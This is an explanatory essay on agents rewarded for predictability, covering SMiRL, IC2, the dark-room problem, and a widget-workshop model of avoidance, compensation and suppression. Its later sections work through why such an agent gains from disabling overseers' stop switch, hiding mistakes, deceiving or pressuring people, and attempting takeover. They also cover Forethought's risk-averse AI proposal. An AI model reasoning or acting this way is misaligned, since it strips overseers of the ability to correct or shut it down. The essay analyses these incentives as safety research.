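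This distribution test answers one of Arbital's objections better than a test that compares actual events would. In a chaotic system like the weather, any movement eventually changes which storms occur, so an agent might conclude that deliberately steering a storm makes matters no worse. But small accidental disturbances hardly change the long-run frequency of storms, while a weather-control system would change it, so the test still distinguishes the two.

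However, as with U and W in the causal model, the result depends on which variable we treat as the source of chance. Suppose the workshop uses a glue that sets faster in a warm room. If the source is the weather, a thermostat makes output steadier by compensating for it without changing it. If the source is the temperature of the room, the same thermostat suppresses it. Replacing the supplier is just as ambiguous, because the workshop's deliveries become steadier while the old supplier may serve its other customers as before. Ashby accepts that we can often draw the boundary between a system and its disturbances in several equally good ways, and adds that practical work requires drawing it somewhere. Here that choice determines what the agent is allowed to do, though it may not matter much to a scientist.

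The test also raises false alarms. Repairing a pipe changes the distribution of leaks, and a supplier that commits to a date will probably deliver more regularly. Both are suppression in the strict sense but are usually welcome.

The test also misses some serious interference. Suppose the agent seizes the supplier but sets deliveries from a list of random numbers with the old mean and variance. It has read the list in advance, so it can adjust production to make exactly 15 widgets every time. The shock U still has variance 9, so the plan passes. A stricter test would be whether the agent has changed the process that produces U (the function h in the causal model), even if the distribution is the same. The takeover would fail this test, but spying on the supplier to predict its deliveries could still pass, since spying need not change h.

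### Consent and reversibility

Consent explains several cases that the distribution test gets wrong. The pipe's owner wants it repaired, and a supplier that promises a delivery date has agreed to the obligation, but the supplier in the takeover plan hasn't agreed to anything. Consent also depends on who is harmed, which a variance measure leaves out. Keeping spare stock is harmless while parts are plentiful, but in a shortage it may leave another workshop with none.

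The test is too strict if everyone affected has to agree. A supplier that loses a contract may object, but customers are still usually free to buy elsewhere. A goat can't agree to a fence, although its owner can. But if only the owner of the source of chance had to agree, the agent could do as it liked with the weather, which affects everyone and has no owner.

The agent can also influence consent. If agreement gives it more ways to reduce variance, it benefits from obtaining that agreement, whether by offering a fair price or by making refusal impossible. Arbital describes a similar incentive in an AI whose programmers approve certain side effects in advance. The AI could look for harmful effects that the programmers would approve by mistake, or steer the programmers towards tasks that suit it. An agent that is a supplier's only large customer might get the delivery date it wants just by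 hinting that it could leave.

A reversibility test doesn't require anyone's agreement, which makes it attractive when the people affected are hard to reach. It correctly favours a fence with a gate over removing the goat for good, and a one-year supply contract over a permanent one. It fails on the takeover plan, because an agent could hand the supplier back after ten years and argue that it had changed nothing permanently, even though the people who worked there would have lost those years. It also matters who can reverse the change, since the goat can't open the gate and depends on the agent to do it. A better test would therefore be whether those affected can undo the change without the agent's help.

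Some good changes are hard to reverse, such as a vaccination, and some are changes nobody wants reversed, such as the repair of a leaking pipe. Reversibility doesn't show whether people want a change, but it is most useful as a precaution when the agent or its designer might be wrong about that.

### When suppression is the task

Sometimes people want to change the source of chance itself. A vaccine makes the person who takes it less susceptible to a disease, which is avoidance. When enough people take it, the disease may also spread less, so even the unvaccinated encounter it less often, which is suppression. Similarly, a wall around a town mainly reduces the town's exposure to the river, while a dam upstream changes the river's flow. The wall isn't necessarily less harmful to others than the dam, since it may send water towards a village on the other bank.

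A blanket ban on suppression would therefore rule out many useful actions. An agent working for a health service could add hospital beds during an outbreak, but it couldn't help prevent the next one. An agent protecting a town from floods couldn't operate the dam, though it could raise the houses and pump out the cellars. In the workshop, the agent would have to keep mopping the floor because it couldn't fix the pipe. By Ashby's law, an agent that can't reduce the disturbances needs better protection or a greater variety of responses, and those responses can burden other people too.

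Arbital's article considers what happens if a designer asks an AI to cure cancer with as few side effects as possible. After a cure, people would notice that they had recovered, hospitals would lose income and the population would grow. An AI that tried to cancel these effects might keep the world's death rate constant by killing other people. The designer could instead exempt all consequences of completing the task from the limit on side effects. But if the task were to paint cars pink, that exemption would also cover a paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are painted.

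According to Arbital, the difference between acceptable and unacceptable consequences may depend on human values that no general measure of impact contains. One fallback it suggests is for the AI to report its large expected effects to its operators, who could then approve the ones they want. That would suit cases like the dam, where the main changes are few enough for people to review. It would work less well for an agent that makes thousands of small arrangements with suppliers, each too minor to report.

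The dam and the takeover plan both replace an irregular flow with a steadier one, and a causal model would class both as suppression. But the town has asked for the dam, through people with the authority to decide about the river. A designer has to specify that permission and its limits in the task. Permission to change the river's flow wouldn't allow the agent to drive out upstream farmers whose water use makes the flow less predictable.

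## What agents trained to reduce unpredictability have done

Several research groups have trained agents rewarded only for making their situation more predictable. These agents had no order for 15 widgets to fill, and the researchers measured unpredictability by entropy instead of the variance of a total. But many of the agents could avoid a source of chance, compensate for it or suppress it, so their behaviour shows which of these responses a reward for predictability can produce.

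### A reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents a reward for reaching familiar states. (The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) During each episode the agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has met so far, which assigns a probability p(s) to every possible state s. The reward for reaching a state is

r = log p(s)

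The reward is the negative of the surprise. Suppose one square of a game board has been full in nine of the ten frames so far. If the square is full again, it adds log 0.9, about −0.1, to the reward. If it is empty, it adds log 0.1, about −2.3. The expected surprise is at least the entropy of the states the agent visits, and the two are equal when the model is accurate. An agent that earns more reward therefore lowers an upper bound on that entropy.

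The reward is closely related to variance. If the model is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the surprise at x is

−log p(x) = (x − m)² / 2σ² + log σ + a constant

For a fixed σ, the agent minimises its squared distance from m, much as Armstrong's AI minimises its squared distance from 15. But m is the average of what the agent has already experienced rather than a target someone set, so an agent with this reward could do very well in the workshop by making zero widgets every day.

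The model changes after each step, so the agent can also affect what will count as familiar later. To let the agent plan for this, Berseth and colleagues include the model's parameters in the state it observes. The agent can then accept some surprise early on to have less later. Their example is a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. Building it is unfamiliar, but conditions inside the finished shelter hardly vary.

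Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in what they call unstable environments, where new and disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. To check for instability, they compared the entropy under SMiRL, under a method that seeks novelty, and under random actions. In DefendTheLine, a scenario from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 43.1 relative to random actions, while novelty seeking lowered it by only 0.3. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9, while novelty seeking raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues treat the pattern in Berzerk as the sign of a stable environment, where they expect SMiRL to do poorly.

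The table sorts the main behaviours by the route each agent took.

| Environment | What the SMiRL agent learned | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | To place each random block so that rows clear and the board stays low | Compensation |
| Doom | To dodge the fireballs that enemies throw | Compensation |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | To keep its balance against random pushes and thrown objects | Compensation |
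| Humanoid sliding towards a cliff | To brace against the ground and stop at the edge | Compensation |
| Haunted house | To find the door to a safe room that its pursuers can't enter | Avoidance |

In Tetris, the trained agent stopped losing and matched an agent that Berseth and colleagues rewarded for surviving. The humanoids fell less often, whereas novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off the cliff. In the haunted house, where the doors moved between episodes, the agent reliably reached the safe room only when it also received a bonus for exploring. Berseth and colleagues also describe agents that shoot enemies in Doom, which is a form of suppression, but in that game they measured damage from fireballs.

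A Tetris player can't influence which block comes next, and the humanoid can't stop anyone throwing things at it, so the table doesn't show that a reward for familiar states favours compensation. If Tetris had a button that stopped the supply of blocks, the reward would not discourage the agent from pressing it, because the board would then never change and would soon become as familiar as a state can be.

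In another Tetris experiment, Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's model in advance with a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent built boards that resembled it. This comes close to giving the agent a set point. It lets a designer choose the state the agent settles in, but doesn't restrict the actions the agent takes to reach it.

### The dark-room problem

An agent that acts only to avoid surprise could go into a dark, silent room and stay there. Critics raised this dark-room problem against the free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. They asked why animals leave their burrows if the theory is right.

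Friston and his colleagues replied that an organism's body and evolutionary history give it expectations, so an animal that expects to be fed will find an empty burrow more and more surprising. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, point out that this reply does not help an artificial agent whose reward contains no preferences. SMiRL's agents avoided the problem largely because their designers put them in environments where no quiet place was easy to reach. The safe room in the haunted house is effectively a dark room, but the designers counted reaching it as a success.

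Retreating to a dark room is an extreme form of avoidance. The agent changes nothing outside the room, so it is useless but not dangerous, at least as long as nobody depends on it. It satisfies its measure by limiting what it sees. The workshop agent could similarly stop reading delivery reports if its reward depended only on the ones it read.

### Hiding, watching and stopping

Rhinehart and colleagues built a small grid world called TwoRoom, in which an agent can either retreat or take control. A wall divides the 5 by 5 grid into an empty room on the left and a room on the right where two particles move about. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. It can move, do nothing, or "tag" a particle in view, which stops that particle permanently. An episode lasts 100 steps. A larger version has a 15 by 15 grid, five particles and a 5 by 5 view.

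The agent can't see everything, so there are several ways to define what should be predictable. It could minimise the entropy of its observations, as SMiRL does when it treats each observation as the state. It could minimise the entropy of its beliefs, where a belief is the probability distribution that its learned model gives to the hidden state of the world at a particular moment. Or it could minimise the entropy of its latent state visitation, which is the average of all its beliefs over the episode. (The "latent state" is the model's own internal description of the world.)

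To see the difference in a simpler case, suppose a single particle jumps at random between two cells and is equally likely to be in either at each step. The table gives the entropy in bits under each measure, ignoring the few steps the agent needs to get into position.

| What the agent does | Observations | Beliefs | Latent state visitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 1 | 1 |
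| Watches the particle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that hides always sees the same empty room but stays uncertain about where the particle is. Watching the particle removes that uncertainty, but the agent's beliefs keep moving from one cell to the other, so their average is spread over both. Stopping the particle does as well as hiding on the first measure and as well as watching on the second. Only the third measure rewards stopping more than both alternatives.

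Rhinehart and colleagues turned these measures into rewards. Let q be the agent's current belief and q̄ the average of its beliefs so far. The "certainty" reward is −H(q), the negative entropy of the current belief. The "niche creation" reward is the expected value of log q̄ under q, which is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs. Averaged over an episode, it comes to roughly the negative entropy of the latent state visitation. Their main method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), adds a term:

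r = E over q of [ log q̄ ] + H(q)

The extra H(q) rewards the agent for its current uncertainty, which is meant to encourage exploration. They also tested a reward for information gain, which is how much each observation changes the agent's belief about the current state.

Each agent was trained three times and evaluated over 150 episodes in total. The table shows the average share of particles stopped and the average share in view. The scripted agent, included for comparison, had full knowledge of the world and instructions to stop the nearest moving particle.

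| Reward or policy | Stopped, small world | In view, small world | Stopped, large world | In view, large world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (SMiRL) | 25% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 26% | 23% |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% | 14% |
| Scripted agent | 98% | 91% | 89% | 46% |

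The trained agents should be compared with one that acts randomly, because an agent that wanders around a tiny grid and tags a sixth of the time will stop many particles by accident. SMiRL stopped far fewer particles than the random agent and often hid in the empty room, an example of the dark-room problem. In the small world, the information-gain agent watched the particles but never stopped one. IC2 suppressed the particles' movement, seeking them out and stopping nearly all of them.

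Under the simple theory, the certainty agent should have looked for the particles, since watching them removes its uncertainty, but it had them in view only 1% of the time. The cause may be its learned model. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to look for objects that its model does not represent, and they trained a separate exploring policy to gather data on such objects.

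The niche creation reward most directly expresses low visitation entropy, yet agents trained on it stopped fewer particles than random actions did, and none in the large world. IC2's extra term evidently made a difference, but the two-cell example doesn't explain why. There, hiding gives IC2 a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, watching gives −1 + 0 = −1, and stopping gives 0 + 0 = 0, so hiding and stopping should be equally rewarding. Perhaps a learned model's belief about an unseen particle keeps shifting instead of staying at even odds, which would make hiding less rewarding in practice. Minimising visitation entropy doesn't reliably produce control; in these experiments it did so only when combined with something that made the agent explore.

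The agents also differed in a Doom arena, where the agent turns on the spot and shoots at approaching monsters. IC2 killed 28.2 monsters per episode, about as many as an agent trained on the game's own reward (28.0). An agent taking random actions killed 14.2, and SMiRL killed 7.6. The niche creation agent killed 10. It shot the monsters it could see and then swung its view back and forth over the area it had just cleared, so it began with suppression and then switched to avoidance.

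In another environment, a box bounces around a room and the agent can freeze it. IC2 usually walked up to the box and froze it. An agent rewarded for both niche creation and information gain tended to trap the box between itself and a wall, where the box kept rattling. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement gave this agent extra information gain.

### Agents that choose whether to lower or raise entropy

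In a world with no chance events, a reward for familiar states teaches an agent to stand still. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix this by letting the agent choose between reducing surprise and seeking it. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm (a method for learning which of several options pays best by trying them) selects either SMiRL's reward or its negative. To judge the choice afterwards, it compares the entropy H of the states visited in that episode with the entropy H_rand that random actions produce in the same environment:

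feedback = | H − H_rand | / H_rand

If random actions give an entropy of 10, the agent gets feedback of 0.5 for either lowering it to 5 or raising it to 15. Hugessen and colleagues reason that a random policy can't control anything because it doesn't react to what happens, so an agent whose entropy ends up far above or below the random level must be exerting some control.

They tested this in Tetris and in two new grid worlds. In Maze, an agent rewarded only for reducing surprise stood in place, while one rewarded for seeking it found the exit. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise and found the exit too. In Tetris, it learned to reduce surprise and consistently survived for the full 200 steps.

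In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random. A caught butterfly stops adding to the disorder, so catching one is suppression. On a large map of 32 by 32 cells, an agent acting at random catches few butterflies, so hunting them can lower the entropy a lot. The adaptive agent learned to hunt them and caught more than half. On a small map of 10 by 10 cells, an agent acting at random already catches most of them. Leaving the butterflies alone changes the entropy about as much as catching the rest, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them.

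The same training method therefore produced an agent that hunted butterflies on one map and one that spared them on the other, though neither acted out of regard for butterflies. The result also depends on comparing the agents with random actions. An agent that did nothing would leave the butterflies alone on both maps, and compared with that, the small-map result would look quite different.

In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, the adaptive agent scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's reward. But in Space Invaders and Seaquest, raising or lowering entropy taught it little about playing well, because agents trained on the game's reward and agents acting at random produced similar entropy.

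### Work from 2026

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between two opposite rewards gives the agent a moving target to learn from. They propose a single reward instead, built from two parts:

information gain about how the world works − λ × expected entropy of the next state under known dynamics

The first part is the surprise that better knowledge would remove. The second, weighted by λ, is the surprise that would remain even with perfect knowledge. The agent avoids tossing a coin it knows is fair, because the toss brings one bit of irreducible surprise and no information. It tries a new switch that either always turns a lamp on or always turns it off, with even odds on which, because pressing it brings one bit of information and no irreducible surprise. Once the agent has learned how everything works, the first part disappears and the agent prefers actions with predictable results.

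Furutanpey and Dustdar aim to have one agent succeed in both Maze and Butterflies with the same settings. Their reward avoids the worst of the dark-room problem because it gives an agent with something left to learn a reason to leave the room. But it doesn't distinguish avoiding unpredictability from suppressing it, since a corner of the map that butterflies never visit is as predictable as a map where the agent has caught every butterfly.

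The dark room has also appeared in language models. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents of three sizes on tasks that include ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. At each step, the agent also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. It gained a small reward when its predictions improved and lost some when they got worse. These amounts could add up to at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task.

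Even with a reward that small, the agents in ALFWorld ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. They had settled into situations that were easy to predict. Wang traces this to the training algorithm, which groups several attempts at a task and rescales the rewards within each group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, nearly all the differences between their rewards come from the prediction rewards. For example, four prediction rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 after rescaling, and rewards ten times smaller would become the same values.

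Wang confirmed this by training agents with prediction rewards at full size, about a third of that size and a tenth of it. All the agents collapsed, with final success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the prediction reward. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and the mechanism is specific to one family of training algorithms. It still suggests that giving a preference for predictability a small weight may not make it safe, because the training process may not preserve that weight.

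Wang's agents retreated instead of taking control, and they had no quantity to keep at a set level. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a language-model agent would do in the workshop, where retreating wouldn't fill the order and the agent might be able to write to the supplier.

### What the choice of route depended on

TwoRoom is the best evidence that the measure matters, because every agent had the same actions and the same view. Those rewarded for predictable observations tended to hide in the empty room, while IC2 tended to stop the particles. What the agent can observe also matters. If it could see the whole grid from anywhere, moving to the empty room would no longer keep the particles out of its observations, and even SMiRL's reward would favour stopping them. Berseth and colleagues similarly say that a designer can shape the agent's behaviour by choosing what its state includes.

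An agent can suppress only the sources of unpredictability that its actions affect. It can't suppress the supply of blocks in Tetris, and it can do nothing about particles if it has no way to tag them. A designer could prevent suppression by withholding the actions that allow it, but that gets harder as agents become more general. An agent that can send emails and spend money has many ways to influence a supplier, and nobody could list them all beforehand.

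Rhinehart and colleagues wanted agents that gain control of their surroundings without being given a task, and they counted each stopped particle as a success. These experiments did not test a safety criterion. No agent was penalized for interfering, and none had a customer's order to fill or a limit on how predictable it should make things. The results show that a reward for predictability can lead a trained agent to suppress sources of chance, but not how often an agent with an ordinary task and a mild preference for low variance would do so.

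Rhinehart and colleagues consider where their method would be undesirable. If several robots used it in the same place, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because they are hard to predict. An agent without safeguards might also trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

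## People as a source of variance, and the risk of trying to control them

Suppose people oversee the workshop and may stop it before it makes anything. To the agent, their decision is one more chance event. Let the probability of a stop be 0.1, whatever the supplier shock turns out to be. Under the fixed plan, the workshop makes 15 + U widgets with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, which averages 13.5. The law of total variance, with the overseers' decision as the known quantity, gives

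0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 225 = 8.1 + 20.25 = 28.35

The supplier contributes 8.1 to the variance, all of it on days when the workshop runs. The overseers contribute the other 20.25, because their decision moves the mean between 15 and 0. They account for 71% of the variance even though they leave the workshop alone nine times out of ten.

If the agent seized the supplier but left the overseers alone, the variance would still be 20.25. If it disabled the overseers' stop switch but left the supplier alone, the variance would fall to 9. Under a plain variance criterion, people's freedom to intervene is therefore the largest source of variance to remove. The low-exposure plan barely helps, lowering the variance only to 21.15. If the agent makes up for the stops by planning for about 16.7 widgets, the variance from the overseers rises to 25.

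These numbers depend on how much a stop reduces production. If the overseers could only reduce it by 3 widgets, their decision would add 0.81 to the variance, and the supplier would be the larger source. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to prevent a full shutdown, the intervention people would need most if the agent were doing something dangerous.

The agent also has harmless ways to make a stop less likely. If the probability of a stop is p, the decision contributes 225p(1 − p) to the variance, so halving p to 0.05 reduces the contribution to about 10.7. The agent could halve p by working so carefully that nobody wants to stop it, or by hiding its mistakes, with the same effect on the variance. Even avoidance, which was harmless against the supplier, can be a problem here. An agent that keeps 15 finished widgets in a warehouse can fill the order after a stop, but if the overseers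 stopped the workshop because the widgets were unsafe, the customer would still get them.

### Systems that make people more predictable

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied SMiRL's reward for familiar states to people's electricity use. Arnold and colleagues simulated an office where a controller sets hourly energy prices and workers shift their consumption to save money. The controller was rewarded mainly for lowering the building's energy cost. They added a weighted SMiRL reward that treated the workers' consumption in each hour of the day as the state, so the controller got more reward when people used energy in the same pattern each day. They describe this as "adjusting people's habits in a stable system", which they think is better for people than having to make sense of an unstable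 one.

With the SMiRL reward weighted at 0.12, the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 training steps, compared with about 110,000 without the SMiRL reward. Both versions ended up equally good at saving money, but energy use was steadier with the SMiRL reward. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and weights of 0.25 or more did worse than no SMiRL reward.

The controller achieved this steadiness by using high prices to push the simulated workers' consumption into a tight peak next to the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same, and that their simulation doesn't account for this. This is a mild form of suppression, since the controller changes the workers' habits but a worker could ignore the prices. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how real people would react, because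 simulated workers can't resent the prices or look for a way around them.

A system may also gain from predictable people even when predictability isn't part of its reward. Stuart Russell has made this argument about recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show someone. Suppose a user is equally likely to want sport or news, and the system can show only one item, so it gets a click half the time. If it can change the user to want only sport, it gets a click every time. A system that maximises clicks therefore has an incentive to change people's preferences as well as to learn them.

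*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to detect such changes before a system goes into use. The method learns a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations and uses it to estimate the shifts a new recommender would cause. It compares these with "safe" shifts, which are defined using reference points such as the user's initial preferences and the preferences that would develop under random recommendations. The designer can then penalize a recommender for moving users' preferences too far from the safe shifts.

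The tests covered recommenders that maximise immediate reward and recommenders that plan ahead. For both kinds, the penalized systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than the unpenalized ones. The estimates ranked the systems in the same order as an evaluation with access to the true preferences. Nobody can access real people's true preferences, but a designer can check whether the model predicts what people click on. The penalty applies to any large shift, so it could discourage a recommender from introducing someone to a new interest, while allowing it to make users more predictable through small shifts.

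### When an attempt at control is too risky

The example has so far assumed that the takeover always succeeds. Real attempts to control people can fail, which is the main reason to doubt that an agent that dislikes variance would make one. If we again ignore the overseers, and the takeover succeeds with probability q and otherwise the workshop makes nothing, the total is either 15 or 0, with variance 225q(1 − q).

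If q, the takeover's chance of success, is 0.9, the variance is 20.25, more than twice that of the fixed plan. The takeover beats the fixed plan only if q is above about 0.958, and beats the low-exposure plan only if q is above about 0.996. The variance is also small when the takeover is almost certain to fail, but then the workshop makes almost nothing on average. Armstrong's utility function gives nearly the same thresholds, 0.96 and 0.996. An aversion to variance may therefore deter weak agents from a takeover but encourage strong ones to attempt it. Giving the agent a good harmless plan also helps, because a takeover then needs a higher chance of success to beat it.

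Oversight has the opposite effect. Suppose, as before, that the overseers can stop the workshop with probability 0.1, and that a successful takeover would remove both them and the supplier's shock.

| Alternative to the takeover | Variance of the alternative | Takeover has lower variance if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no overseers | 9 | 0.958 |
| Low-exposure plan, no overseers | 1 | 0.996 |
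| Fixed plan, overseers may stop the workshop | 28.35 | 0.852 |
| Low-exposure plan, overseers may stop the workshop | 21.15 | 0.895 |

An agent on the fixed plan would accept a risk of failure of almost 15% if overseers might shut it down, compared with about 4% without overseers. The possibility of a shutdown makes ordinary work riskier, so gambling on escape looks better by comparison. Overseers can still deter the agent if their presence also makes a takeover much less likely to succeed.

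The deterrent also depends on failure leaving the agent worse off. Suppose the agent tries to talk the supplier into giving up control, and the workshop goes on making 15 + U widgets if the supplier refuses. The variance from making the attempt is 9(1 − q), which is below 9 if there is any chance of success. So an agent that minimises variance might rule out a coup but keep trying to persuade, pressure or deceive people whenever a failed attempt would leave it no worse off.

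### Paying AIs that dislike risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes making AIs risk-averse as a safety measure. An AI might turn out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and might rebel to achieve them. Forethought suggests training AIs so that each extra unit of resources, such as money or computing power, matters less to them than the last. A misaligned AI would then prefer a small, fairly reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over the world.

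The recommended utility function for an AI with wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is. The function never rises above 1, so even the whole universe is worth only a limited amount. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars. Rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5, so the AI cooperates if

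0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought calculates that this sum is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year.

An AI can also be too risk-averse. With a much larger α, it would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Similarly, the workshop agent rules out a coup but keeps trying to influence the supplier, because small, nearly certain gains appeal to an agent that dislikes risk.

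The bargain works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that this might not be true of an extremely powerful AI, but expects people to build less powerful ones first and to pay them for work on AI safety. Critics reply that the proposal may only delay a takeover attempt until it is more likely to succeed. They also argue that payment can secure good work only where people can tell good work from bad, which is hard in safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the work, or auditing parts of it.

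Training also might not produce this attitude at high stakes, where it matters. Developers can afford to offer real gambles only for small amounts, while a takeover would be a gamble for everything. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes and then testing it at astronomically high ones. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. The experiment tested choices between gambles, which are easier to test than how an AI would behave if it had a real chance to seize power.

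### Risk in resources and variance in outcomes

Disliking risk in one's own resources is different from disliking variance in the result of a task. Forethought's AI always wants more money and is cautious with what it owns, while the workshop agent wants exactly 15 widgets and doesn't care what it owns. Forethought notes that most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but funds pay them in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. A designer could similarly pay a risk-averse AI to keep the number of widgets steady, which might bring back the incentive to control the supplier.

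The two attitudes coincide if the AI would spend its pay on something in the wider world. Forethought imagines an AI that wants more paperclips. Whatever the AI does will slightly change where people are and when they meet, and eventually which people are born and which companies they found. The long-run number of paperclips is therefore very uncertain. A successful takeover would remove much of this uncertainty, because the number would no longer depend much on human personalities or decisions. This gives a risk-averse AI a reason to rebel.

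Forethought calculates that this reason is very weak. Suppose a successful rebellion yields 1,000 extra paperclips, and the probabilities are again 50% for success and 51% for payment. Without uncertainty about the wider world, the AI cooperates for a payment worth about 392.95 paperclips. Adding the same random noise to every outcome except a successful rebellion raises that payment to at most 393.18, however large the noise.

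This happens because a failed rebellion leaves the AI exposed to the noise too. Under this utility function, the damage from noise is proportional to 0.5 if the AI rebels, which is its chance of failing. If it cooperates for a payment of x, the damage is proportional to

0.49 + 0.51 × e^(−0.01x)

The second term covers the case where the AI gets paid, and it shrinks as the payment grows. Once x is above 393.18, the sum is below 0.5, and extra noise hurts rebellion more than cooperation.

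An agent that ranked the same options by variance would behave quite differently. If the noise has variance σ², rebelling gives a total variance of 0.5σ² + 250,000, where the second term comes from the spread between 1,000 paperclips and none. Cooperating gives σ² plus the variance of the uncertain payment, which is about 38,600 for a payment of 393. The agent therefore rebels once σ exceeds about 650 paperclips. Without the payment, it would rebel only once σ exceeded about 707, so the offer makes it slightly more willing to rebel. Forethought's reassurance doesn't extend to an agent that simply minimises variance, because a payment can't compensate it for the unpredictability of other people.

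Forethought's own design has a related weakness. Its utility function gives great weight to the worst outcomes, so if an AI with this function cared only about human welfare, a tiny risk of a terrible future might lead it to refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good. At the extreme, it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent an even worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without other constraints.

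### Agents with randomly chosen desires

An agent might lean towards predictable options even if nobody gave it a preference for low variance. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studies this by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. These desires assign a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value.

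Gallow first assumes that every outcome has the same expected desirability, that each outcome's possible desirabilities are distributed symmetrically around that value, and that learning how much the agent wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much it wants the others. Under these assumptions, given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, so the odds would be even if its only options were the fixed plan and the takeover plan.

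A bias appears with three or more options, under stronger assumptions. The numbers must all come from the same bell curve, and no outcome can result from more than one act. (Gallow thinks this second condition suits real decisions, since an agent may care about how an outcome came about.) The probability that the agent chooses act A then rises with

‖P_A‖ = √( sum over outcomes of P_A(outcome)² )

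Here P_A gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does A. The quantity is 1 for an act whose outcome is certain and about 0.71 for one with two equally likely outcomes. Gallow says that an act with a higher value of this quantity "leaves less up to chance".

The bias arises because averaging reduces extremes. The value of a guaranteed outcome is a single random draw, while the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two draws, which is usually closer to the middle. A guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely than a coin toss to be the best option available, and also more likely to be the worst. With one guaranteed outcome and two coin tosses to choose from, the agent picks the guaranteed outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

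This bias is weak, and it isn't an aversion to variance. Like entropy, Gallow's measure ignores how far apart the outcomes are, so the fixed plan and the low-exposure plan both score 0.71 if U is +3 or −3 with equal probability. The result is also weak evidence about agents trained for a particular task, since their desires are unlikely to be random in this way.

Gallow warns against concluding that such an agent would probably eliminate humans to make the world more predictable. A world without people might not be more predictable, and even if it were, the attempt to eliminate them could depend heavily on how they responded. In the workshop example, suppose a takeover has a 60% chance of success and could fail in any of a hundred equally likely ways. The takeover would then score about 0.60, lower than the fixed plan, so it leaves more to chance than letting the supplier carry on.

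## Measuring variance against what would have happened without the agent

The workshop's output varied before the agent arrived, and a designer might not want the agent to remove all of that variation by any means it can find. The designer can express this by comparing the agent's results with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or followed a stated default. In the workshop, the baseline is the existing routine, which yields 15 + U widgets. The designer keeps the preference for low variance and adds a penalty for departing from the baseline.

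### Three penalties in the workshop

The penalty could compare the spread of the totals, the totals themselves, or the supplier's deliveries:

- The shortfall penalty is the amount by which the variance of the total falls below the baseline's variance of 9. It is 0 if the variance is 9 or more.
- The tracking penalty is the variance of the difference between the actual total and the baseline total, with the same supplier shock in both.
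- The source penalty is the mean squared change in the supplier shock itself.

The compensating plan yields 15 + U/3, which has variance 1, so the shortfall penalty is 8. With the same shock, the baseline yields 15 + U, so the totals differ by −2U/3, and the tracking penalty is 4/9 × 9 = 4. The supplier delivers what it would have delivered anyway, so the source penalty is 0. In the table, C is again the coin in the lottery plan.

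| Plan | Difference from baseline total | Shortfall penalty | Tracking penalty | Source penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan | C | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Fixed plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-exposure plan | −2U/3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Compensating plan | −2U/3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Takeover plan | −U | 9 | 9 | 9 |

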